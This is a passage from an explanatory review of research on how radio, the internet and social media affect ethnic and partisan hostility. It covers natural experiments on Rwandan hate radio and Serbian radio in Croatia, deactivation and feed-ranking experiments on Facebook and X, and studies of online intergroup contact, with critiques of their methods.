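Radio allows natural experiments because hills block its signal from some villages but not from their neighbours. Across a whole country, villages with and without reception would differ in other ways, because stations put transmitters near the audiences they want, so researchers compare villages in the same district. Even there, a village behind a hill may be poorer or farther from a road, and an armed gang may reach it later, so researchers also adjust for distance and altitude.

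### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1993 Hutu extremists in Rwanda founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which mixed popular music and gossip with propaganda against the Tutsi minority. During the genocide of April to July 1994, which killed at least 500,000 Tutsi, RTLM's broadcasters called for their extermination. They also told Hutu listeners that the authorities would not punish them for killing Tutsi, and threatened those who refused to join in.

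Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared 1,065 Rwandan villages. He used engineering software to predict radio reception from the terrain, and measured participation in the genocide by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 509,000 across the country. A simple comparison of villages with good and poor reception would have been misleading, because the main transmitter stood in the north-west, where fewer Tutsi lived and where Tutsi rebels advancing from the north stopped the killing sooner. He instead compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for altitude and distance from the transmitter. In this comparison, reception was unrelated to population, distance from a main road or the other characteristics he could check.

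In simplified form, he estimated:

log(number prosecuted) = β × share of village with reception + adjustments for terrain, distance and commune

The estimate of β was about 0.5, so full reception multiplied the number of people prosecuted by e<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65, compared with no reception. Few villages had full reception or none. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning 2018) reports from the same data that the signal reached only a tenth of the area of the median village, and that only about one village in ten had reception in at least half of its area. An increase in reception of one standard deviation, a more typical difference, raised participation by 12 to 13 per cent.

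Militia violence also spread between villages, and was higher in those whose neighbours within ten kilometres could receive RTLM, regardless of their own reception. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spread in violence by people outside the militias. In total, he attributed the participation of about 51,000 of the people prosecuted, or 10 per cent, to the station. About 22,000 of them had joined militia violence, 16,000 of those through the influence of neighbouring villages.

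He found no similar effect from Radio Rwanda, a much less extreme government station, which suggests that the effect came from RTLM's content rather than from radio itself. Reception might have affected the courts rather than the killing, so he also checked a household survey. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception reported more deaths among their children, mainly sons.

Danning's main objection is that reception is a poor measure of listening. About 34 per cent of Rwandan households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20 per cent of people had reception. Rwandans often listened in groups, and many farmed on slopes where the signal was better. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

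The objection is sound, but if people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the comparison would tend to understate the station's effect, because the villages differed less in what they heard than the map suggests.

Danning also tested whether radio reception helps predict violence. Yanagizawa-Drott's model identified the more violent of two villages 64.4 per cent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 per cent of the time without it. This counts against the estimate, although radio might have caused a tenth of the violence and still added little to the predictions, since most villages had similarly poor reception.

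Other research suggests that radio played a smaller part in the genocide. According to Danning, Nyseth Brehm compared whole communes and found no relation between RTLM coverage and killing, but Yanagizawa-Drott had avoided that comparison because the transmitter's location could distort it. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them. He also noted that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* quotes his argument that radio messages mattered only within "a broader context of violence", and points out that an estimate like Yanagizawa-Drott's cannot disprove it. Both accounts may be true if radio persuaded a few local leaders who then recruited their neighbours in person.

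Danning worked for FIRE, a free-speech organisation that published his summary of the research, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*. In it, he says his results cast "serious doubt" on the idea that hate speech moves ordinary people to violence. He is more cautious in his academic article, where he accepts that the broadcasts had some effect on particular killings, since announcers sometimes said where to find victims. RTLM probably increased the killing, but the 10 per cent figure is a rough estimate.

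### Serbian radio in Croatia

RTLM's broadcasters wanted violence, but a station can also worsen relations with people it isn't addressing. In *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (2012), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues studied Croatian villages near the Serbian border, where Croats and Serbs had fought a war from 1991 to 1995. Some of these villages could receive Serbian public radio, which promoted Serbian nationalism to listeners in Serbia and which Croats can easily understand.

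The researchers took a portable radio to the centre of 139 villages and could hear a Serbian public station in 16 of them. In the 2007 election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won about 7 per cent of the vote, and their share was 2.3 percentage points higher in villages where the radio picked up the Serbian station. Graffiti such as "Kill a Serb" were about twice as common in those villages. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect on the nationalist vote. Sixteen villages is a small number, but the pattern did not depend on one or two of them, and it also appeared in a larger sample of 417 villages using predicted signal strength.

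DellaVigna and colleagues also asked people whether they listened, which Yanagizawa-Drott could not do. In a street survey of 70 people, 74 per cent of those in villages with reception listened to Serbian radio at least occasionally, against 38 per cent of those elsewhere. Most listened for the non-political content, according to the version published in 2014. They liked the music and heard the news along with it.

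The team then ran a randomised experiment in which 80 Croatian students listened to 15 minutes of radio and rated several ethnic groups on a feeling thermometer. Students who heard Serbian public radio rated Serbs lower than those who heard only Croatian stations did, but their ratings of Bosnians and Hungarians did not change. An independent Serbian station that was neutral towards Croats had a similar but weaker effect. None of the news items mentioned the war between the two countries, but one song on the public station was about a Serbian commander accused of war crimes in Croatia.

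This result counts against the theory that people dislike each other because they know too little about each other. The Croats heard what Serbs broadcast for one another, without a propagandist in between to distort it, and they liked Serbs less. However, a state broadcaster doesn't represent a whole nation, and listening to it involves none of the cooperation that Allport thought necessary for contact to reduce prejudice.

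### A radio drama about reconciliation

Ten years after the genocide, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced a Rwandan radio soap opera called *Musekeweya*, or *New Dawn*. In it, two communities fall into violence over land and government favours, and a young couple from opposite sides start a coalition for peace. The writers never mention Hutu or Tutsi, because the censors would not have allowed it.

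Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested *Musekeweya* with a randomised experiment. She matched twelve communities in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to the programme and the other to a soap opera about health. Forty adults in each community, 480 in all, gathered every month for a year to hear four episodes each time.

The drama hardly changed people's belief in its lessons. Both groups gave similar answers on whether violence builds up gradually and whether bystanders share responsibility for it. *Musekeweya* listeners were, if anything, less likely to believe that traumatised people can recover, although the programme taught that they can.

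Their answers about how people ought to behave changed more. They were more willing to say that people should speak up when they disagree, that trusting others is not naive, and that people should talk about painful experiences. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have been about 40 per cent likely to do so after a year of *Musekeweya*. Listeners also reported more empathy, in the sense of imagining the thoughts or feelings of prisoners, genocide survivors, poor people and political leaders. Paluck reports changes in their behaviour too, including more open dissent and more cooperation.

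She concludes that media can change social norms, meaning people's sense of what others do and approve of, without changing their private beliefs. Her questions don't separate the two as clearly as her theory does. "I advise my children" to marry within the group counts as a norm, but it could just as well express a personal belief. Both groups agreed equally with the statement most plainly about other people, that there is mistrust in the community. The experiment also had only twelve communities, so chance differences between them could matter more than a sample of 480 suggests.

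*Musekeweya* and RTLM reached Rwandans on the same kind of radio, often in similar groups, and had opposite effects. But Paluck mostly measured what people said in peacetime, while Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation in killing during a war, when refusing to take part could be fatal. Paluck's experiment does not show that a better soap opera could have stopped the genocide.

### Broadband, mobile internet and social media

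Hills affect internet access less than radio reception, so researchers look for other accidental variation in access. Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2017), in *The Hostile Audience*, used differences between American states' right-of-way laws, which govern where companies may lay cables. These laws affected how many people could get broadband, but legislators did not write them with party hostility in mind.

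Such a law can serve as an instrumental variable, which Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, describe as something that affects exposure but is not believed to affect the outcome itself. In the simplest case, researchers divide one difference by another:

effect of exposure = difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure

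Both differences are between places where the instrument favours exposure and places where it does not. In the Croatian study, for example, reception raised the extreme nationalist vote by 2.3 percentage points and the share of people who listened by 31 points. If reception affected votes only through listening, then listening raised the extreme nationalist vote by 2.3 ÷ 0.31, or about 7 points, among people who listened because the signal reached them.

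The division also magnifies errors. Suppose states with favourable cable laws have 10 percentage points more broadband, and their residents rate the other party half a degree colder for reasons unrelated to broadband. The method would then wrongly attribute 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5 degrees, of coldness to broadband. The estimate is valid only if the instrument is linked to the outcome solely through broadband, which researchers can argue for but cannot prove.

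Using surveys from 2004 and 2008, Lelkes and colleagues found that broadband access increased hostility between Democrats and Republicans in both years, among people with both low and high interest in politics. It also led partisans to read and watch more partisan media, which the researchers consider a likely cause of the increased hostility. Most Americans did not yet use social media, so the study is evidence about the effects of the news choices broadband offered, not of feed algorithms. The finding is also compatible with the larger rise in polarization among older Americans, who were gaining internet access about as fast as the young at the time.

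Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya followed the spread of 3G mobile internet across 116 countries and found that approval of governments fell as coverage grew, but only where the state did not censor the internet. In Europe, populist opposition parties gained votes. The effect depends on who is in power and what other media people have. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that internet access in Malaysia reduced support for a government that was itself populist and authoritarian. Right-leaning digital media increased far-right voting mainly in southern Europe, while strong public broadcasting seemed to limit the effect in the north. Losing faith in a government is also different from disliking an outgroup.

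Studies of hate crime give more direct evidence about relations between groups. Bursztyn and colleagues studied the Russian social network VK, which spread further in the home cities of students who had attended university with its founder, because those students' friends joined early. Using this variation as an instrument, they found that VK increased ethnic hate crime only where nationalist sentiment was already strong, and that the effect was largest for attacks by several people together.

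Müller and Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany, using interruptions in time instead of differences between places. When anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook, and the link weakened during Facebook and internet outages. This design avoids one of the problems with the Rwandan study because, as Danning observes, people can walk to a place with better reception but cannot move to another week. Towns with many Facebook users may still react more strongly to the news for other reasons, so the argument depends heavily on the outages. Outages of Facebook alone are better evidence about Facebook, since an outage of the whole internet also stops people from reading news sites and sending messages.

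### What decides the direction

In these studies the content mattered more than the medium. Radio raised violence when broadcasters called for it, made no measurable difference when they did not, and increased reported empathy when scriptwriters aimed to. But broadcasters do not control how listeners respond. Even a neutral Serbian station made the Croatian students somewhat colder towards Serbs.

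The effect of radio and the internet depends heavily on what the audience already feels. Danning cites two studies that match the result for VK in this respect. Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts on Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had long been strong, but reduced them where it had been weak. Chan and colleagues found that broadband increased racist hate crime in the United States only in areas that already had more racism.

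In Croatia, however, the radio had less effect in villages that had suffered more in the war, probably because people there didn't need to be reminded of it. Media may therefore most influence people who are hostile enough to respond but haven't yet made up their minds.

A technology can also increase violence without making anyone more hateful, by helping people who already want to attack find each other and their victims. RTLM's announcers read out the licence plates of people trying to escape. The spread of militia violence between villages and the group attacks linked to VK suggest coordination, although neither rules out persuasion.

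Mobile phones are a useful comparison because they carry no broadcaster's message. In the studies Danning reviews, better phone coverage was associated with more collective violence in Africa, but with less violent conflict in Myanmar and fewer attacks on government and coalition troops in Iraq. People can use phones to gather a mob, but neighbours can also use them to warn the victims or call the police.

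## Randomised experiments on social media platforms

The studies of radio and broadband compared whole communities, so the researchers had to argue that those communities were otherwise alike. On social media, researchers can randomly assign individuals to different conditions. Most of these experiments have found little or no effect on feelings towards the other side. In Bosnia, people who left Facebook became colder towards other ethnic groups.

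### Leaving Facebook in the United States

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. They reported higher well-being, knew less about the news, and used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

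Issue polarization fell among those who left. Affective polarization also fell, but by so little that it could have been chance, according to *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021). Perhaps people who follow the news less closely are slower to pick up their party's line on each issue, which would not make them like the other party any better. Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues later ran a similar experiment in Bosnia.

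The second American experiment was more than ten times larger. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and analysed 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been using the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly chose 27 per cent to receive $150 for leaving the platform for the six weeks before the election. They paid the others $25 to leave for only the first of those weeks, so that both groups would be about equally likely to drop out or to guess what the researchers hoped to find. The experiment therefore measures the effect of staying off the platform for the remaining five weeks. Participants who left lost their feeds but could still message friends on WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger.

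Some people logged back in and gave up the payment. The researchers therefore measured how far each person had complied:

compliance = (average use in the control group − the person's use) ÷ average use in the control group

The researchers measured use as the share of days on which someone viewed at least five items. If the control group used Facebook on 80 per cent of days and one participant used it on 20 per cent, that participant's compliance is 0.75. They used random assignment as an instrument for compliance, much as Lelkes and colleagues used cable laws as an instrument for broadband.

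For both platforms, the effects on affective and issue polarization were "precisely estimated and close to zero". Leaving reduced political participation, mostly online, and seemed to reduce knowledge of general news. It may also have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* found, in the same experiments, that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD among those who left Instagram. A similarly small improvement in polarization would probably have been detected too.

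For the 2020 election, this study deserves more weight than its predecessor, but it still depends on unusual volunteers. Of the 673,388 people who clicked on the Facebook invitation, only about 8 per cent agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate their accounts. Facebook may have the largest effect on people who would not give it up for $150.

### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia and Cyprus

Asimovic and colleagues ran their experiment from 7 to 14 July 2019, the week when Bosnians commemorate the Srebrenica genocide and talk about the war more than usual, online and offline. They recruited Facebook users who followed at least one news or political page, and randomly assigned some to deactivate their accounts. The researchers expected those who deactivated to become friendlier towards other ethnic groups, because they would miss a week of angry posts.

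Instead, leaving Facebook lowered an index of regard for other ethnic groups by 0.24 standard deviations (SD) among the 353 people who finished the study. Ratings on the feeling thermometer fell by the same amount. Willingness to cooperate with other groups fell by 0.21 SD, though the evidence for this is weaker, and opinions of the other groups' character hardly changed.

The most likely explanation is that participants replaced Facebook with conversations among their own ethnic group. They most often reported spending the extra time with friends and family. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, says in *How Do Social Media Influence Ethnic Polarization*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, that this "led us to suspect" they were seeing more of their own group. A Serb who leaves Facebook in a mixed town would still meet Bosniaks and Croats at work or in shops. In a town where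 nearly everyone is Serb, the same person may have no contact with them, and conversation at home that week may well turn to the war.

The researchers checked this against census figures. Leaving Facebook clearly lowered regard for other groups in the less diverse half of towns but had no effect in the more diverse half. The result held for three measures of diversity. It also fits the exception in Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model, in which the internet widens people's contacts if their neighbours are more alike than they would choose.

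Ordinary Facebook use meets few of Allport's conditions for contact. But Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats understand each other's languages, so a user can read what members of another group write, or see a friend getting on well with one of them. Asimovic and colleagues suggest that this indirect contact may have helped.

However, the researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the result, and the census measures who lives in a town, not whom a participant talked to. In addition, 35 per cent of those told to leave Facebook dropped out after learning their assignment, compared with 25 per cent of those told to stay. The dropouts looked similar on the characteristics the researchers had measured, but they may have differed in others.

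*Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the experiment in Cyprus and found no overall effect on attitudes towards other ethnic groups. As in Bosnia, the effect depended on how diverse people's offline networks were, but only among participants from 2021. The results therefore give some support to the explanation based on offline networks, and none to the claim that leaving Facebook generally makes people colder towards other ethnic groups. The effect of leaving probably depends a good deal on what people do instead.

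Deactivation's other effects have been more consistent. It reduced anxiety in the United States, Bosnia and Cyprus. It also reduced news knowledge, though the evidence for this is less certain in Cyprus. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a report on another deactivation experiment, reports similar effects on knowledge and well-being.

*Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a much broader planned experiment, in which more than 8,000 people in 23 countries would reduce their social media use for two weeks. The researchers intend to measure outcomes including attitudes towards other groups and exposure to online hostility, and to compare countries by income, inequality and democracy. The plan contains only pilot data, from 894 people in three countries.

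### Opposing views and opposing news

Bail and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, media organisations and opinion leaders on the other side politically. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

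Levy (2021) offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets, whose posts then appeared in subscribers' feeds. *Social Media and Polarization Slides* (2024) reports that 17,130 people answered the follow-up survey and that about half of those offered outlets subscribed to none. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that outlets from the opposing political side reduced affective polarization by 0.96 points on the feeling thermometer, or about 0.03 standard deviations.

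The two results can both hold because Bail and colleagues measured positions on policy, while Levy's 0.96-point result concerns feelings about a party. Levy found no clear change in political opinions. After reading opponents' views, the same person could hold their own policy positions more firmly and also dislike their opponents slightly less. The studies also used different material, and a tweet by an opposing politician is more likely to be an attack than an ordinary news report is. Levy's participants could turn down any outlet they didn't want, whereas Bail's were paid to follow an account whose politics they had not chosen.

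### The Meta experiments of 2020

Alongside the deactivation study, academics and Meta researchers tested changes to the feed. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their issue polarization and affective polarization did not change detectably. Removing reshared posts did not change users' attitudes either, though it reduced their knowledge of the news.

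Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether Facebook polarizes people by showing them mostly content from those who agree with them. Like-minded friends, pages and groups supplied most of what American users saw. The researchers cut this content by about a third for 23,377 users. These users then saw more content from sources on the other side and less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not change on any of eight measures, including affective polarization and extremity of opinion.

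These results are hard to reconcile with a strong, rapid effect of like-minded sources. They are weaker evidence about political hostility, because political information and news made up only a small fraction of what users saw from those sources. Much of what the researchers removed was presumably about other subjects, such as holidays or children.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that the experiments did not fully remove the algorithm's influence. A participant with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found in their own algorithmic feeds and shared. In the study of like-minded sources, the posts available to each participant also depended on what other people had seen and shared. Both problems would make the measured effects smaller than the real ones.

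Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* argues that other evidence is probably more informative than these experiments, and calls the debate "distressingly non-quantitative". A rough calculation supports this criticism. In Boxell and colleagues' data, American affective polarization grew by 1.08 SD in 42 years, or about 0.006 SD every three months. Even if Facebook had caused the entire rise at a steady pace, an experiment that split 23,000 people into two equal groups could not detect three months of it, because the margin of error would be about ±0.026 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce that margin.

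The Meta experiments therefore rule out large effects that appear or disappear within months, but not small ones that build up over many years. That doesn't make the slow effects likely, and the same article concludes that social media probably does not account for most of the American rise, partly because of the trends across time and countries described earlier.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

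Later researchers changed feeds without a platform's permission. They asked volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can rearrange a web page before the user sees it.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran a randomised experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features, and about one post in ten did.

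The 1,256 participants used X for ten days, with no change to their feeds for the first three. In one experiment, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds were unaltered.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 points warmer than their control group did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated it 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each result alone is fairly weak because its interval comes close to zero, but together they are more convincing, since the two experiments changed exposure in opposite directions and feelings moved accordingly. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few are likely to have answered to please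 the researchers. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports no detectable difference between Republicans and Democrats.

Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with three years or more of change in American feelings towards the other party. The comparison is generous, because they surveyed people the day after a week of altered feeds and cannot show that the effect lasted. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but the later survey found no difference in emotions.

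This experiment may have worked when Meta's had not because Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by content, while the Meta studies selected them by date or source. Whether or not a source agrees with the reader, it may post anything from recipes to insults, so selecting by source does not reliably select for content. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that the extension acted directly on the posts a participant saw, so other people's feeds interfered less with the results.

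The theory that engagement-based ranking raises hostility assumes that hostile posts attract more reactions and that seeing them increases dislike. The experiment supports the second assumption, since removing hostile posts reduced dislike. The evidence for the first is weaker. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An algorithm that ranks by engagement might therefore promote hostile posts simply because they are political.

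Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, found more support for that half. They hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms, and the posts they wrote became less toxic. Toxic posts are not always about politics, which may explain part of the difference.

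### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues altered the feed that X's algorithm produced, while Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm itself in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, using a setting that let users choose between the two. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching it on and of switching it off.

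Switching on the algorithmic feed moved some opinions to the right. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those given the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who kept their old feed. The algorithm group also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration, inflation and crime, and had a lower opinion of Ukraine's president. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 SD, but affective polarization did not change.

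Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions, although three times as many people took part in that part of the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. A purely chronological feed would then have shown them 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than appeared in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off will still see posts from the activists they began to follow.

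This could also explain why the chronological feeds in the Meta experiments had so little effect, since participants still followed the accounts they had found through the algorithm. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because people had chosen their original setting themselves, and those who had chosen a chronological feed were older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who bother to choose a setting may also react differently to a new one.

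The opinion shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the algorithm pushed the parties further apart on policy without making their supporters like each other less. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to compare these groups reliably.

Switching the algorithm on changes many things at once and adds much more entertainment, whereas the browser extension changed only the number of hostile posts. This may explain why the unchanged feelings differ from Piccardi and colleagues' results. X's algorithm and its users may also have changed between the two summers.

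### Five rankings over six months

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers competed to design feeds that would improve relations between political groups. Stray and colleagues tested three of the entries and two designs of their own on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. This test also used a browser extension, but it covered all three platforms together and ran for about six months, from before the 2024 American election until after it.

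The first design ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning. The second did the same and also ranked posts with insults or moral outrage lower. The third replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative view. The fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

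Together, the five designs reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because people became cooler towards their own side. Stray and colleagues measured empathy between the groups and found no significant change. Support for political violence and knowledge of the news didn't change either, though general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

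Two of the five designs had statistically significant effects individually. Adding news reduced polarization by 0.044 SD, and moving kinder posts up and insults down reduced it by 0.042 SD. The estimates for the other three were also reductions, but the results don't show which of the five was best.

An effect this small could be due to chance. The researchers had planned to test ten outcomes. If none had changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 40 per cent probability that at least one would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The five designs agree, but all were compared with the same control group, so if that group happened to be a little more polarized, all five would seem to work. However, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, points out that Piccardi's and Levy's experiments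 also found reductions of one or two points. The most reasonable reading is that the effect is small but real.

The new feeds lowered an index of users' experiences on the platforms by 0.038 SD, slightly more than they lowered polarization. The drop in the index was mainly due to the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes. People spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X.

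The experiment suggests that the effect of such a change lasts through months of use, but it cannot establish the blog post's claim that the effects are "permanent, and potentially compounding". One-off interventions, such as a single conversation or video, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 points, but the blog post says their effects wear off.

### What trials on individuals miss

The table sets out the main experiments. Feelings and positions on policy have separate columns, because no experiment clearly changed both.

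| Change | Participants | Duration | Feelings towards the other side | Positions on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, United States, 2018 | Fewer than 2,000 | 4 weeks | No clear change | Less polarized |
| Leaving Facebook or Instagram, United States, 2020 | 19,857 and 15,585 | 6 weeks, against 1 for the control group | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Leaving Facebook, Bosnia, 2019 | 353 | 1 week | 0.24 SD lower regard | Not tested |
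| Following opposing accounts on Twitter | About 1,650 | 1 month | Not the main outcome | Republicans more conservative |
| Subscribing to opposing news on Facebook | 17,130 in the follow-up | About 2 months | Gap 0.96 points smaller | No clear change |
| Chronological feeds, 2020 | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| A third less from like-minded sources, 2020 | 23,377 | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
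| Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 1,256 | 10 days, 7 with altered feeds | 2.11 points warmer or 2.48 colder | Not tested |
| X's algorithm switched on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | No detectable change | To the right when switched on, no change when switched off |
| Five alternative rankings | 9,386 | About 6 months | Gap 1.5 points smaller | Not reported |

In all these experiments, nearly everyone around the participants carried on as before. Critics of social media, as Felton (2026) points out, are mostly worried about its adoption by a whole population. A simple model shows the difference:

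*y* = *a* + *b* × (own use) + *c* × (share of friends who use it)

Here *y* is a person's dislike of the other party, and own use is 1 for a user and 0 for someone who has left. If one person leaves while all their friends stay, that person's dislike changes by *b*. If everyone leaves, it changes by *b* + *c*. An experiment on scattered individuals measures only *b*, however many people take part.

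A message sometimes has a larger effect on recipients' friends than on the recipients themselves. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports a randomised experiment with messages encouraging 61 million Facebook users to vote in the 2010 American elections. The message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote. Another 280,000 voted because a close friend had received it, so a study of the recipients alone would have missed more than four fifths of the effect.

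For this reason, Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect individual trials to underestimate the effects of social media. That is plausible where behaviour spreads from friend to friend, as voting did. For polarization, *c* could be positive or negative. If everyone left Facebook, political arguments might become rarer or move to another platform. In an all-Serb town in Bosnia, people might talk even more to their own group if everyone left the platform.

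The model also leaves out politicians and journalists. A senator with a million followers will not soften their tone because a few thousand volunteers have installed a browser extension, but might if insults stopped reaching voters. A newspaper that gets many of its readers through Facebook might write different headlines if Facebook changed how it ranked them. Stray and colleagues suggest that both groups may change their behaviour if widely used algorithms favour constructive posts, and Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that removing Facebook altogether could change what the media cover. No experiment in the table tested these effects.

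Deactivation studies can also miss lasting effects, because leaving a platform need not undo what joining it did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare these studies to asking long-standing users of a language app to stop for a week. The users would remain nearly as fluent, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, people on X keep following accounts after the original exposure ends.

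Because of these limits, an experiment on individuals could miss harm to a society, but the limits are not evidence that the harm exists. That evidence has to come from studies of whole communities, such as those that linked broadband to party hostility and VK to hate crime. If social media made each user much more hostile within weeks, the effect would have shown up in the large experiments. Social media could still have a slow effect, or one that works through politicians and the press.

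Researchers could measure *b* and *c* together by randomising whole groups of connected users, so that a participant's friends get the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend this method and say that platforms already use it to test their own products. The estimates are less precise than when individuals are randomised, because a trial with 20,000 people in 40 communities has only 40 units to compare. The same problem limited Paluck's radio experiment, which had twelve communities.

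## Experiments that brought opposed groups together online

The experiments on feeds changed which posts people saw. Other researchers have arranged for opponents to talk to each other online, choosing the partners, the topic and sometimes a joint task. Most of their studies report less prejudice afterwards, but the more rigorous ones have had less encouraging results.

### Averages across many studies

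Imperato, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Allport meets Internet*, combined 23 studies of online contact with 6,576 participants. The groups ranged from Jews and Arabs in Israel to rival factions in a computer game. Online contact was associated with prejudice 0.36 standard deviations lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.45). Bianchi (2024), in *Does Digital Intergroup Contact Reduce Prejudice?*, analysed 88 samples totalling 9,385 people and found a smaller difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Communicating with real people had a larger effect than activities such as interacting with computer-controlled characters.

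Both averages mix experiments with surveys, in which people report contact they chose for themselves. In Imperato and colleagues' data, the average was 0.46 SD in the surveys and 0.29 SD in the experiments. The difference could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if tolerant people seek out more contact. The researchers warn against treating their overall average as the effect of contact.

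In *Virtual Encounters, Real Impact?*, Voronin and Stieglitz reviewed 30 studies, published between 2012 and 2025, of contact on social media, and counted 27 that found improved attitudes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because half of the studies were surveys and only 11 were experiments. Contact included browsing other people's posts in 27 of the 30 studies, direct communication in only four, and collaboration in none. The count of improved attitudes also seems too high, because they describe one set of experiments that failed to establish an effect but do not list it among their three exceptions.

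Relations got worse in those exceptions, which involved political opponents in Colombia and Northern Ireland, rival basketball fans, and Americans' attitudes towards Chinese people during the pandemic. Voronin and Stieglitz blame settings that emphasised division, since the same platform features had been associated with better attitudes elsewhere.

### Contact people choose and contact they are given

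In *Intergroup ethnocentrism and social media*, Gelovani, Theocharis and colleagues (2024) report a 2017 survey of 4,532 people in France, Britain and the United States. People who spent more time on Twitter were less inclined to think their own ethnic group superior, but time on Facebook showed no such link. The study illustrates the difficulty with surveys, because the researchers had to assume, as they openly state, that tolerance did not influence who used Twitter heavily.

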